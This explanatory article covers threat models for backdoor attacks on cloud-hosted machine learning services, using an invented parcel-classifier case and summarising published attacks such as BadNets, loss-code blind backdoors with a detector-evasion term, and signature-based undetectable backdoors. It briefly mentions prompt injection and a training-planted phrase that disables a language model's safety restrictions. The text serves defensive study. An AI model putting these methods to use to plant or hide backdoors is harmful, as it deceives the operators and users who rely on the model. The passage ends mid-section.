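# Threat models for backdoor attacks on cloud-hosted machine learning: access to training data, gradients and submitted inputs

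## What a backdoor is and what a hosted model service does

In machine learning as a service (MLaaS), a cloud company trains, adapts or runs a model, and customers pay to use it over the internet through a programming interface (API). A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model works as its owner expects on all other inputs, so ordinary use gives the owner little reason to suspect a backdoor. Whether someone could plant and use a backdoor in a given service depends on their access to the training data, the model's internals, and the inputs the model later receives.

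### From collected data to deletion requests

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell machine learning as a service (MLaaS). *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the interfaces into training APIs, through which a customer builds a custom model, and prediction APIs, which take an input and return an answer. Customers typically pay per query and receive the answer without the model's architecture or its weights (the numbers the model learned in training).

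A hosted model service involves four main parties. The provider runs the service, and the customer pays to train or deploy a model on it. Contributors are the people whose data enters training, whether or not they know it. End users send inputs to the finished model. In an invented example, a courier firm wants software that sorts photographs of parcels into "intact" and "damaged". The firm is the customer and a cloud company is the provider. The contributors are drivers, who photograph parcels and mark each one as intact or damaged. The end users are depot clerks, who run new photographs through the model to decide which parcels go to the claims desk.

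Building the model starts with collecting those photographs and ticks. The provider then trains a model on them or, more likely, fine-tunes one, which means continuing the training of an existing general-purpose model on the courier's smaller set. Fine-tuning brings in contributors the courier has never met. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that developers of general-purpose models often gather data from many sources across the internet, and that separate organisations often handle collection, training and deployment. After a test on photographs held back from training, the model goes live and the clerks start sending queries.

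Few models stay as they were on that day. Parcels and cameras change, so the firm retrains. Vassilev and colleagues report that operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant because the normal signals drift. If the courier does the same with the clerks' photographs, queries submitted this spring become training samples next summer, and the end users who submitted them become contributors of training data.

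Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask a provider to delete their data. The provider may respond with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen samples from a trained model. Ideally, the result matches a model trained from scratch without them. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes a service of this kind built on crowd-sourced data, in which the provider collects data, trains and evaluates a model, looks for signs of poisoning, deploys the model, and then honours removal requests. Any legitimate user can contribute data and later withdraw it.

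Two firms may also share the provider's role. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) assumes that an outside developer trains the model and hands it to an owner, who hosts it and processes deletion requests. A threat model for such a service has to include both the developer and the owner.

### A backdoor in a parcel classifier

Suppose one driver steals from parcels and wants the torn ones to pass as intact. He puts a small orange sticker on the lower left corner of some damaged parcels, photographs them, ticks "intact" and uploads the pictures. The sticker is the trigger, "intact" is the target label, and each doctored photograph is a poisoned sample. If he supplies 400 of the firm's 40,000 photographs, his poisoning budget is 400 samples, or 1 per cent. Training fits the model to these pictures too, and the sticker is the feature they share. Afterwards the model still labels a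 torn parcel "damaged" unless it has an orange sticker. BadNets, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2017 and call the first backdoor poisoning attack, used the same method, with a small patch on images as the trigger.

Triggers take many forms. Vassilev and colleagues mention a facial recognition attack that used sunglasses and earrings. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested four kinds of text trigger: inserted words, an inserted sentence, a particular sentence structure and a Biblical style of writing.

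The driver's plan depends on controlling the labels. If a clerk ticked the boxes instead, the clerk would mark a torn parcel as damaged with or without a sticker. The driver could then use a clean-label attack, putting stickers on parcels that really are intact and letting the clerk label them correctly. Kirci and Gursoy explain that this is harder because the rest of the photograph already fits the label, so the model relies less on the trigger. Clean-label attacks usually take more poisoned samples, but they require less control. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against attackers who control the labels.

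Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but there are other ways. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also considers attackers who control the training procedure or edit a pre-trained model directly, and Abad and colleagues also list malicious code as a method. Each of these methods requires more access than a driver has.

### Measuring a backdoor

An attacker wants two things from the finished model, and each has its own measure.

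Clean accuracy = correctly labelled clean test inputs ÷ all clean test inputs

Attack success rate = triggered inputs that receive the target label ÷ all triggered inputs whose true label is something else

Suppose the courier firm tests its poisoned model on 1,000 ordinary photographs, then adds the sticker to the 400 that show damage and tests those again.

| Test photographs | Number | Model answers "intact" | Model answers "damaged" |
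|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, no sticker | 600 | 576 | 24 |
| Damaged, no sticker | 400 | 28 | 372 |
| Damaged, sticker added | 400 | 380 | 20 |

Clean accuracy is (576 + 372) ÷ 1,000, or 94.8 per cent. The attack success rate is 380 ÷ 400, or 95 per cent. A firm that ran only the first two rows would measure decent accuracy and miss the backdoor.

The last words of the second formula determine which samples count. Kirci and Gursoy leave out test samples that already belong to the target class, whereas Abad and colleagues define the rate over triggered inputs in general. If an unpoisoned model produced the first two rows and stickers didn't affect its output, its "attack success rate" over damaged parcels alone would be 28 ÷ 400, or 7 per cent, which is its ordinary error rate on those parcels. Over all 1,000 parcels with stickers on, the rate would be (576 + 28) ÷ 1,000, or 60.4 per cent,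 even though the model has no backdoor. Anyone who relies on a published success rate should check the denominator and the rate for an unpoisoned model.

Published figures can be as lopsided as the invented ones. With a BadNets-style patch and one poisoned image for every hundred clean ones, Alam and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 100 per cent and a clean accuracy of 83.05 per cent on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. On a set of traffic signs, the two figures were 99.99 and 94.01 per cent. They call clean accuracy "benign accuracy", as do Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Backdoor Learning*, a widely used survey. Clean accuracy also needs to be compared with that of the same model trained on clean data, because a drop below that level could give the attacker away.

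### One training step and two gradients

Training repeats a small step many times. The model makes predictions for a few training samples, and a formula called the loss combines the errors into one number, which is larger when the predictions are worse. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight, taken separately, increased slightly. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step with other samples.

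A model with a single weight w shows the arithmetic. Let it predict w × x for an input x, and let the loss L be the squared distance from the right answer y. With w = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 3, the prediction is 1 and the loss is 4. The parameter gradient is

∂L/∂w = 2(wx − y)x = −8.

With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9. The prediction rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44.

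Now leave the weight at 0.5 and ask how the loss responds to the input. This is the input gradient:

∂L/∂x = 2(wx − y)w = −2.

The minus sign means that a smaller x makes the prediction worse. Reducing x to 1.9 raises the loss to about 4.20 without changing the model. In a real image classifier, the parameter gradient has one entry for each weight, and the input gradient has one for each colour value of each pixel.

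Attackers use the parameter gradient to craft poisoned samples, because it shows which way a sample will push the weights when the victim trains on it. They use the input gradient to find changes to an image that shift the model's answer, which helps them design triggers and adversarial examples.

Computing either the input gradient or the parameter gradient exactly requires the model's weights, which a hosted service normally keeps to itself. But if the prediction API returns confidence scores, an outsider can estimate the input gradient by altering the input slightly, querying again and comparing the scores. Vassilev and colleagues describe a family of attacks, zeroth-order optimisation, that works this way. This method doesn't work for the parameter gradient, because a prediction API doesn't let the caller change the weights. An attacker who wants parameter gradients must compute them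 on a surrogate model that he has trained or downloaded, and the results may not carry over to the hosted model. A threat model that grants the attacker "gradient access" therefore has to specify which gradient and of which model. Some attackers, such as the driver with the stickers, need neither gradient.

### Attacks that resemble backdoors

Ordinary poisoning also works through training data, but its aim is damage across the board. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) contrasts the two: availability poisoning lowers accuracy on all test samples and uses no hidden trigger. A driver with a grudge could upload thousands of wrongly ticked photographs and make the classifier useless. The firm would probably notice, because the damage shows in the accuracy figures that operators already watch. A backdoor leaves those figures nearly alone. (Targeted poisoning lies in between. It changes the answer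 for a few chosen inputs, again without a trigger.)

With an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input until the model gives a different answer, usually with a change computed for that one input. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) both distinguish this from a backdoor, whose trigger is prepared in advance and works on any input. The distinction is a useful rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Researchers have found single small perturbations that fool an image classifier with no backdoor on most pictures, and some backdoors use triggers that vary with the input. A safer criterion is whether anyone tampered with the model. In principle, one can test this by running the suspicious input on a copy trained without the suspect data. If the copy also fails,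 the suspect data did not cause the weakness.

Prompt injection targets models that take instructions in ordinary language. Such a model receives its operator's instructions and outside material as one stream of text, so an attacker can write instructions into the material. If the courier used a language model that also read delivery notes, an instruction in a note to record the parcel as intact would be an injection. It can work because the model follows instructions, and the attacker doesn't need to tamper with training. Prompt injections and backdoors can look alike from outside. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which poisoned training data made a chosen phrase switch off a language model's safety restrictions. The phrase arrives in a prompt, but this is a backdoor because the phrase has its effect only as a result of training. The clean-copy test would separate these cases too,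 though a customer who only queries a hosted model has no clean copy to try.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, includes only the attacker's goal and capabilities. NIST's taxonomy treats knowledge as a separate dimension, which is more useful for hosted services because providers hide their models' internals from people whose data they accept.

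In the driver's threat model, his goal is for damaged parcels with a sticker to pass as intact. He knows that a classifier exists and that his photographs feed it. He can upload photographs, choose their labels, and put stickers on parcels that clerks will later photograph. If he moves to another depot and can no longer reach the parcels, the backdoor stays in the model but he cannot trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues list attacker capabilities ranging from control of training data to query access, and observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. However, an attacker who controls the training code does not need to poison the data.

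The terms white-box and black-box describe the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Alam and colleagues distinguish a still weaker position, that of an attacker who never queries the model at all, and the driver is in that position.

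The literature does not use terms such as "white-box" consistently. Abad and colleagues use them for control as well as knowledge, so their white-box attacker can be someone who trains a backdoored model and releases it. NIST treats control and knowledge separately. A contributor can poison a model without ever seeing its weights. Someone who has downloaded the public model from which a service was fine-tuned can study all of that model's weights but may have no way to change the hosted one.

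## List who can touch which part of the service

A threat model for a hosted service can start as a drawing with a box for each part of the service, from where data comes in to where answers go out. Notes beside each box list who can read its contents and who can change them. A first attempt for the courier's parcel classifier might look like this.

| Part of the service | Who can read it | Who can change it |
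|---|---|---|
| Store of photographs and ticks | Courier's data team, provider | Drivers (by adding photographs), courier's data team, provider |
| General-purpose base model | Anyone, if its developer published the weights | Its developer, before release |
| Training code | Provider; anyone, for open-source parts | Provider, maintainers of the open-source parts |
| Finished model file | Provider; the courier, if the service allows downloads | Provider, anyone with write access to the storage |
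| Photographs sent to the live model | Clerks, provider | Clerks, anyone who can put a sticker on a parcel |
| Answers | Clerks, provider | Provider |

The two columns differ in almost every row. Read access gives an attacker knowledge, which Vassilev and colleagues say can be crucial for the stronger, white-box attacks. But planting a backdoor requires change access to at least one part of the service.

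Six rows are probably too few for a real service. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 components, based on platforms at Uber and Google. Several are easy to forget, though someone has write access to each of them. One component checks fresh data for anomalies before training, another helps to label it, and a "feature store" keeps processed inputs for reuse in other models. After training, a repository holds successive versions of the model, and an online test compares a new version with the old one on a small share of live data.

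The entries should cover programs and accounts as well as people. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that a training process typically needs only read access to its datasets. If the courier's training job also has write access to the photograph store, which it doesn't need, anyone who takes over the job can alter the data for every later run.

Storage accounts matter for the same reason. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes security tests that an IBM team began with stolen credentials. On Amazon's SageMaker platform, read-only permissions were enough to copy a customer's model. To replace the model's files, the team needed write access to the underlying storage but still only read access to SageMaker. Hawkins used the replacement to run code on the server rather than to plant a trigger, but the same permission would presumably let an intruder swap in backdoored weights. A reviewer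 who looked only at SageMaker permissions would have listed that intruder as read-only.

### NIST's six capabilities

Names and accounts soon make for a long list. The NIST taxonomy groups what they can do into six capabilities, which are easier to compare with published attacks:

- Training data control means inserting or modifying some of the training samples. A driver who uploads doctored photographs has it.
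- Label limit is really a restriction: the attacker cannot choose the labels of his samples. A driver works under it if a clerk ticks the boxes.
- Model control means changing the model's parameters. An intruder who can overwrite the model file has it, and so does a participant in federated learning, where many clients train one model together and send weight updates to a server.
- Source code control means changing the training program or a library that it uses. The maintainer of an open-source package has some of it in every cloud service that installs the package.
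- Testing data control means altering the inputs that the deployed model receives. A driver who puts stickers on parcels has it.
- Query access means submitting inputs and receiving predictions. NIST's own example is a model that a cloud provider hosts as MLaaS, where any paying customer can do this.

Query access and testing data control are easy to confuse, but an attacker can have either without the other. The driver changes the model's input but never learns its output. A rival firm with an account on the same platform might be able to query a model without touching any parcel that the courier's clerks will photograph. Bitton and colleagues further separate attackers who receive confidence scores from those who receive only the final decision, and they add a separate category for people who can manipulate what a sensor records, for instance by altering an object in front of a camera.

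### Whether a backdoor needs both data capabilities

A provider with a locked training set would be wrong to rule out backdoor attacks. The NIST taxonomy says that only backdoor attacks require control of both training and testing data, but it also includes backdoor attacks that don't require control of the training data.

Vassilev and colleagues accept control of the source code as a way to mount a backdoor attack, particularly when a customer outsources training. They also describe architectural backdoors, which are malicious changes to the model's structure and require access to its design or the training environment. In TrojNN, another attack they describe, the attacker works out a trigger from the trained network and then retrains the network on outside data that contains the trigger. This requires access to the model but not to the victim's training data.

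Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, go further. They sort backdoor attacks by the point at which the attacker gets in, and they rate poisoned code as the route with the weakest assumptions. Its author sees neither the training data nor the architecture of the models that his code will help to train, yet he could reach more victims than any other attacker on their list. ("Weakest" refers to what he must know about the victim. Getting malicious code into a widely used library may be hard.)

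The remark's claim about training applies only to backdoors planted by data poisoning. Its claim about testing holds up better, because a backdoor does nothing until an input contains the trigger, though "control" may be too strong a word. Gao and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that treats black-framed glasses as its trigger. Many people wear such glasses for unrelated reasons, and the backdoor would respond to them too.

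It is safer for a threat model to assume that a backdoor attack needs a way to change the model, through data, weights, structure or code, and a way for a trigger to appear in the model's inputs. Securing the training set blocks only one of the ways to change the model.

### What different services expose

How many of these capabilities an outsider has depends largely on what kind of service it is.

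A prediction-only service gives outsiders the least access. They send inputs to a model the provider has already trained, so they have query access and some control over testing data. A backdoor in such a model has to come from the provider, a supplier, or public data that the provider collected.

With one-time training, the customer supplies a dataset, the provider trains a model on it, and nobody changes the model afterwards. Contributors can poison the data only until training starts, so they have to choose a trigger before the model exists and can't send corrections if the model doesn't learn to respond to it.

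Continual training, which Bitton and colleagues treat as normal in production systems, removes that deadline. Each round gives contributors another chance. Vassilev and colleagues list three real incidents of poisoning, and all of them involved models that kept learning after release. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. The third group submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. Nothing in these accounts involves a hidden trigger, so they are evidence that outsiders can reach the training data of such services, not that anyone has used the access for a backdoor. (A service that honours deletion requests gives contributors one more way to change the model after deployment.)

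In customer fine-tuning, the customer chooses the examples, while the provider keeps the base model and runs the training. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor through the customer's contributors or through whoever made the base model.

Gao and colleagues define outsourced training as an arrangement in which the customer supplies the data and the architecture and the provider controls the training. The customer must therefore also decide whether to trust the provider. Fine-tuning on a closed platform is a version of this arrangement. Abad and colleagues note that customers of such platforms cannot control or inspect the resulting model and must use it as it is. This also rules out many defences, because nearly 60 per cent of those they reviewed work on a finished model and generally assume that the defender can analyse and modify it.

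### What two providers' documentation allowed in 2026

Services change category, sometimes within months, so it helps to check the provider's current documentation before filling in any boxes. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide carried a notice that the company was winding down its fine-tuning platform. New users could no longer join, but existing users could start training jobs "for the coming months", and models they had already tuned would keep running until OpenAI retired the base model. In August, OpenAI's technical reference still listed three methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation.

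OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide explains that a customer who uses this method submits prompts with pairs of responses. The model learns which kind of response people prefer, so the preference serves as a label. If the courier asked its clerks to pick the better of two replies, the clerks would have label control, even if nobody in the firm thought of it as labelling.

The wind-down reduces one kind of exposure, but a model poisoned through its tuning data in 2025 could stay in service after its owner can no longer repair it by retraining it on clean data on the platform. The owner could then stop using the model or build a replacement elsewhere.

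Microsoft's Azure documentation page *fine tuning*, in a mirrored copy from April 2026, lists GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among the models that customers can tune. An "Azure AI User" may train a model but only an "Azure AI Owner" may deploy it, although a customer can create a custom role that combines the two. Separating the roles puts a second person between a poisoned training job and the live service. How much that helps depends on what the owner checks, since a backdoored model would pass an ordinary accuracy test. Amazon and Google set their own rules, so a threat model for a service on either platform also needs to list who can train and deploy models.

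### Roles against capabilities

The next table shows which of NIST's capabilities each main role has in a service that fine-tunes a base model on customer data. A "no" in the "Labels" column means that the person works under the label limit. The conditions in the cells need to be checked for each particular service.

| Role | Training data | Labels | Model weights | Training code | Live inputs | Queries |
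|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer | Yes | Yes | Only through training jobs | Settings only | Yes | Yes |
| Contributor | Own samples | If contributors label their samples | No | No | If able to alter what end users submit | Only with an account |
| End user | If the service retrains on queries | If it also learns from corrections | No | No | Own inputs | Yes |
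| Developer of the base model | Only the base model's data | Only the base model's labels | Before fine-tuning | Only the base model's code | No | Only with an account |
| Maintainer of a code library | Only through the code | Only through the code | Only through the code | Own library | Only through the code | Only with an account |
| Intruder with write access to storage | If stored there | If stored there | If stored there | If stored there | If inputs pass through it | No |

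One person can occupy several rows and have the capabilities of each. The thieving driver has a contributor's control over training data and labels as well as access to the parcels, which is all his attack needs. Colluders can pool their capabilities in the same way, so a contributor who can't reach any parcels can carry out the same attack with the help of a friend in the depot.

### What "grey-box" leaves out

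Many papers reduce a whole row of this table to one term, and "grey-box" is the least informative of these terms. Abad and colleagues give two examples of it. In the first, a defender can read the model's weights but doesn't have its training data. In the second, an attacker can inject samples into part of the training data but controls neither the model nor the training procedure, and may be unable to read anything.

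The boundary between grey-box and black-box attackers is also unclear. Abad and colleagues count someone as a black-box attacker if he puts stickers on stop signs in the hope that the pictures will end up in a training set. By that standard, a driver who uploads doctored photographs is a grey-box attacker. He becomes a black-box attacker if he instead puts stickers on parcels and waits for the firm to retrain on the clerks' photographs, though he poisons the same model either way.

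Vassilev and colleagues define "grey-box" only by what the attacker knows, so the driver would get the same label in both cases. A technician who can open the model file but not the photographs is a grey-box attacker under their definition, even if he can't change anything.

A threat model labelled "grey-box" should therefore also specify what the attacker can read and what he can change. Yes or no may still be too coarse for some entries. The questionnaire in *FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment framework, includes a question on how easily an attacker could find or build a dataset similar to the training set, with answers from "very easy" to "very hard". If the system scores public reviews, the attacker could scrape similar data from the platform. The courier's photographs of torn parcels would be harder to imitate, though a driver could take his own.

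### How often outsiders have access

The table shows who could have access, but not how common that access is. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). They tested an anonymous 43-item questionnaire on ten people, then ran it from 21 April to 6 July 2023, asking each respondent to describe a single project. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and professional Slack groups, and did not pay them. About a third of the respondents worked in companies with fewer than 50 employees, and just over half had models in production.

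| Access for third parties | Share of all 271 respondents |
|---|---|
| Training data closed | 71.6% |
| Training data open | 6.6% |
| Training data open and queries possible | 4.7% |
| Queries and outputs open, training data and weights closed | 32.8% |
| No access to data, weights, queries or outputs | 25.1% |

The 4.7 per cent that meets the standard assumptions for a backdoor by data poisoning amounts to about 13 people. On this evidence, outsiders can query a model far more often than they can reach its training data.

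More than one service in twenty may be exposed. The questionnaire offered three answers about access: open to third parties, "under access control", and not accessible at all. The published figures do not show the second answer separately. That answer would cover the courier's drivers, who upload through company accounts, and most contributors to a cloud service with a login page, so the 71.6 per cent may include projects like the courier's.

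Even if third parties cannot reach a company's training data, some of it may come from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before the company collects it. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 47.1 per cent of respondents who said that third parties could not reach their training data used nothing from public sources. About 42 per cent (the sum of the reported bands) took at least 1 per cent of their data from such sources, and 10 per cent took more than three quarters.

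Of all respondents, 48.1 per cent said they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3 per cent said they use none. The "developer of the base model" row therefore applies to roughly ten times as many projects as the 4.7 per cent figure covers.

Grosse and colleagues also compared their respondents' answers with 32 backdoor papers from an earlier review. Twenty of the papers altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and the other 12 altered less. Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data from public sources as a rough measure of what an outsider could alter in practice. They estimated that at most 10.7 per cent of respondents got 10 to 30 per cent of their training data from public sources, while 20.4 per cent got a smaller share and 30.3 per cent got none. They conclude that researchers have overestimated how much training data an attacker can alter.

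Older papers seem to assume that an attacker controls too much of the training data. Public data comes from many places, so a single attacker is unlikely to control more than a small fraction of it. This criticism has since lost some of its force. Abad and colleagues found that papers on defences most often use poisoning rates of 1 and 5 per cent. Measuring poisoning as a percentage probably understates the problem, and it may be the wrong unit if an attack needs a fixed number of samples however large the dataset is.

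The survey has other limitations. Respondents could report only the access they knew about at their own companies, so Grosse and colleagues warn that real exposure may be higher. A quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the four main access questions. The sample leans towards Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6 per cent, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited respondents through contacts and online groups. They asked whether respondents trained their models on their own servers or in the cloud, but did not break down the access figures by the answer, so the survey gives no separate rate for hosted services.

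The survey also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. That made sense for a survey about training data, but the figures therefore don't cover firms that rent a finished language model and write prompts for it.

A later questionnaire for practitioners, in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), lists the possibility that an attacker "might be able to poison the training data" among its threats. Answers about this threat show what practitioners worry about, but they cannot update the 2023 figures on who has access.

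## Decide whether the party that trains the model is trusted

Whoever trains the model can access almost every part of the courier's service. If the trainer is trusted, the threat model can cover only outsiders who can do no more than contribute data. If the trainer isn't trusted, the threat model has to specify what the customer could notice after training.

The trainer is often the cloud provider, but it could also be a consultancy that delivers a finished model for the courier to host elsewhere. A provider that also runs the live model can change its answers at any time without planting a backdoor. A consultancy loses control of the model on delivery, so it would need a backdoor to influence the answers after that.

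### What the customer can check

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied a customer who outsources training but doesn't fully trust the trainer. The customer tests the finished model on samples the trainer has never seen and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy. The trainer may alter the data, the training settings or the weights, but not the model's design, so he can't attach a second network to detect the trigger.

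The first experiments used a standard set of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Each of 90 networks was trained to misclassify one particular digit as another when the pixel was lit. On clean images, their error rates were never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images.

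They then trained a detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored detectors were supposed to read a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

| Detector | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
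| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that such networks pass validation, and on overall accuracy two of the three would pass easily. The middle column is less favourable to the attacker. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points with the bomb sticker, which a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. But the customer would need an honest model for comparison, and people who outsource training usually don't have one. (Gu and colleagues suggest that the target accuracy could come from a simpler model trained in-house.)

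They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, though this result comes from a single photograph.

In another experiment, fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. The customer downloaded a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7 and 70.2 per cent for a network built from a base network without the backdoor. When the attacker amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of 20 before release, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on triggered signs and 68.3 per cent on clean ones.

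In 2017, people obtained base models in ways that made such a substitution easy. Gu and colleagues found that 22 of the 39 models in the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular download site, had no checksum to show whether the file had changed. Another model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures for published models. A signature identifies who released the file, so it helps against substitution but not against a dishonest developer.

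### An attacker who supplies only the loss code

A trainer has far more access than a backdoor requires. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), the attacker controls only the part of the training program that computes the loss. The attacker knows the model's task, the likely designs and the general kind of data, but never sees the training data, the program while it runs, or the finished model.

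The attacker's code computes the ordinary loss on each small batch of training samples. It also copies samples from the batch, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label he wants and measures a second loss on them. It then returns a weighted sum:

ℓ_blind = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor + α₂ℓ_evasion

The third term is optional and trains the model to evade a particular backdoor detector. The rest of the program minimizes this sum as it would a normal loss, so the model learns the backdoor along with its ordinary task. The poisoned samples exist only in memory during training, so inspecting the stored dataset would not reveal them.

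The attacker never sees how the model responds, so he can't choose good values for the α's in advance. Instead, his code calculates them during training. It computes the parameter gradient of each loss, then finds the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the main loss has gradient (2, 0) and the backdoor loss has gradient (0, 1). The squared length of the combination is 4α₀² + α₁², which is smallest when α₀ = 0.2 and α₁ = 0.8. The combined gradient is then (0.4, 0.8), and a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. The attack therefore uses exact parameter gradients, which are computed on the victim's computer and which the attacker never sees.

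Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on several tasks:

| Main task | Trigger and effect | Main accuracy, clean → backdoored model | Backdoor accuracy, clean → backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | One pixel; model answers "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Count faces | One pixel; model identifies four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood"; model answers "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

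In the last row, the clean model already gave the attacker's answer 53 per cent of the time, so the backdoor added 45 percentage points. The attacker in that experiment also needed no access to the live inputs, because any reviewer who mentioned the director would trigger the backdoor. The face counter is worrying because its backdoor gave the model a second task that invades people's privacy.

The automatic balancing may matter less than the paper suggests. In a test with two backdoors in one model that read two-digit numbers, accuracy on the main task was 96.0 per cent with balancing and 94.5 per cent with fixed equal weights. Both backdoors worked more than 93 per cent of the time either way, so an attacker who roughly guessed the weights might do well enough.

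Routine tests might not catch such an attack. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular code repositories checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Their evasion term also defeated the detectors they tried and lowered main-task accuracy by less than one point.

One proposed defence detects the extra computation that the attack requires. The attack's second loss needs another pass through the model, which changes the graph of computations that the training program builds. An expert can check and sign the correct graph, and the program can compare its own graph with the signed one at every training step. The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code. It could protect a provider from a malicious library maintainer, but a dishonest provider could switch the comparison off.

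### What "undetectable" means

Backdoor research often repeats a cycle in which one team publishes an attack, another detects it, and a third evades the detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest trainer could end this cycle by planting an undetectable backdoor. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a model that approves loans. The trainer keeps a secret key, then sells applicants small changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

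They define a backdoor as two algorithms. The first trains a model and also produces a secret key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a slightly altered input for which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test A can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, which means that

|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]|

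is negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, which plays a role like the length of an encryption key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n.

Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe the access of the person looking for the backdoor. The trainer has full control in both cases. A "white-box undetectable backdoor" is therefore one that is undetectable to someone with white-box access, not an attack that needs white-box access.

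### A digital signature as the trigger

The construction for black-box detectors works on any model. It uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The trainer builds the public key and the checking procedure into the model, which then treats part of each input as a possible signature. Write the input as a message w, a single bit y and a signature σ. If h is the original model and its answers are coded as 1 and −1, the backdoored model answers

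- (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y);
- h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The trainer sets the bit y to choose the model's answer, creates a signature, and writes both into the input. Suppose the input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values. A 2,048-bit signature plus y would change at most 2,049 of them, or 1.4 per cent, and each change could be tiny.

Someone testing the model through its API would have to forge a valid signature to find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that queries cannot detect this backdoor if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on their existence. The result implies that no amount of practical testing through an API can rule out a backdoor planted by the trainer.

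The construction is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make a new one. Only the key holder can use the backdoor, whereas anyone who finds an ordinary weakness in a model can use it.

A customer who can download the model's weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor than one who can only query it. The construction doesn't hide the signature check, so an expert who read the network might recognise it. The expert still couldn't produce a triggered input, but could extract the public key from the model and, if the customer keeps input logs, search them for valid signatures.

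### Tampering with random numbers

The second construction is meant to survive inspection of the weights. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that sends each input x through many cosine functions and trains only the final layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

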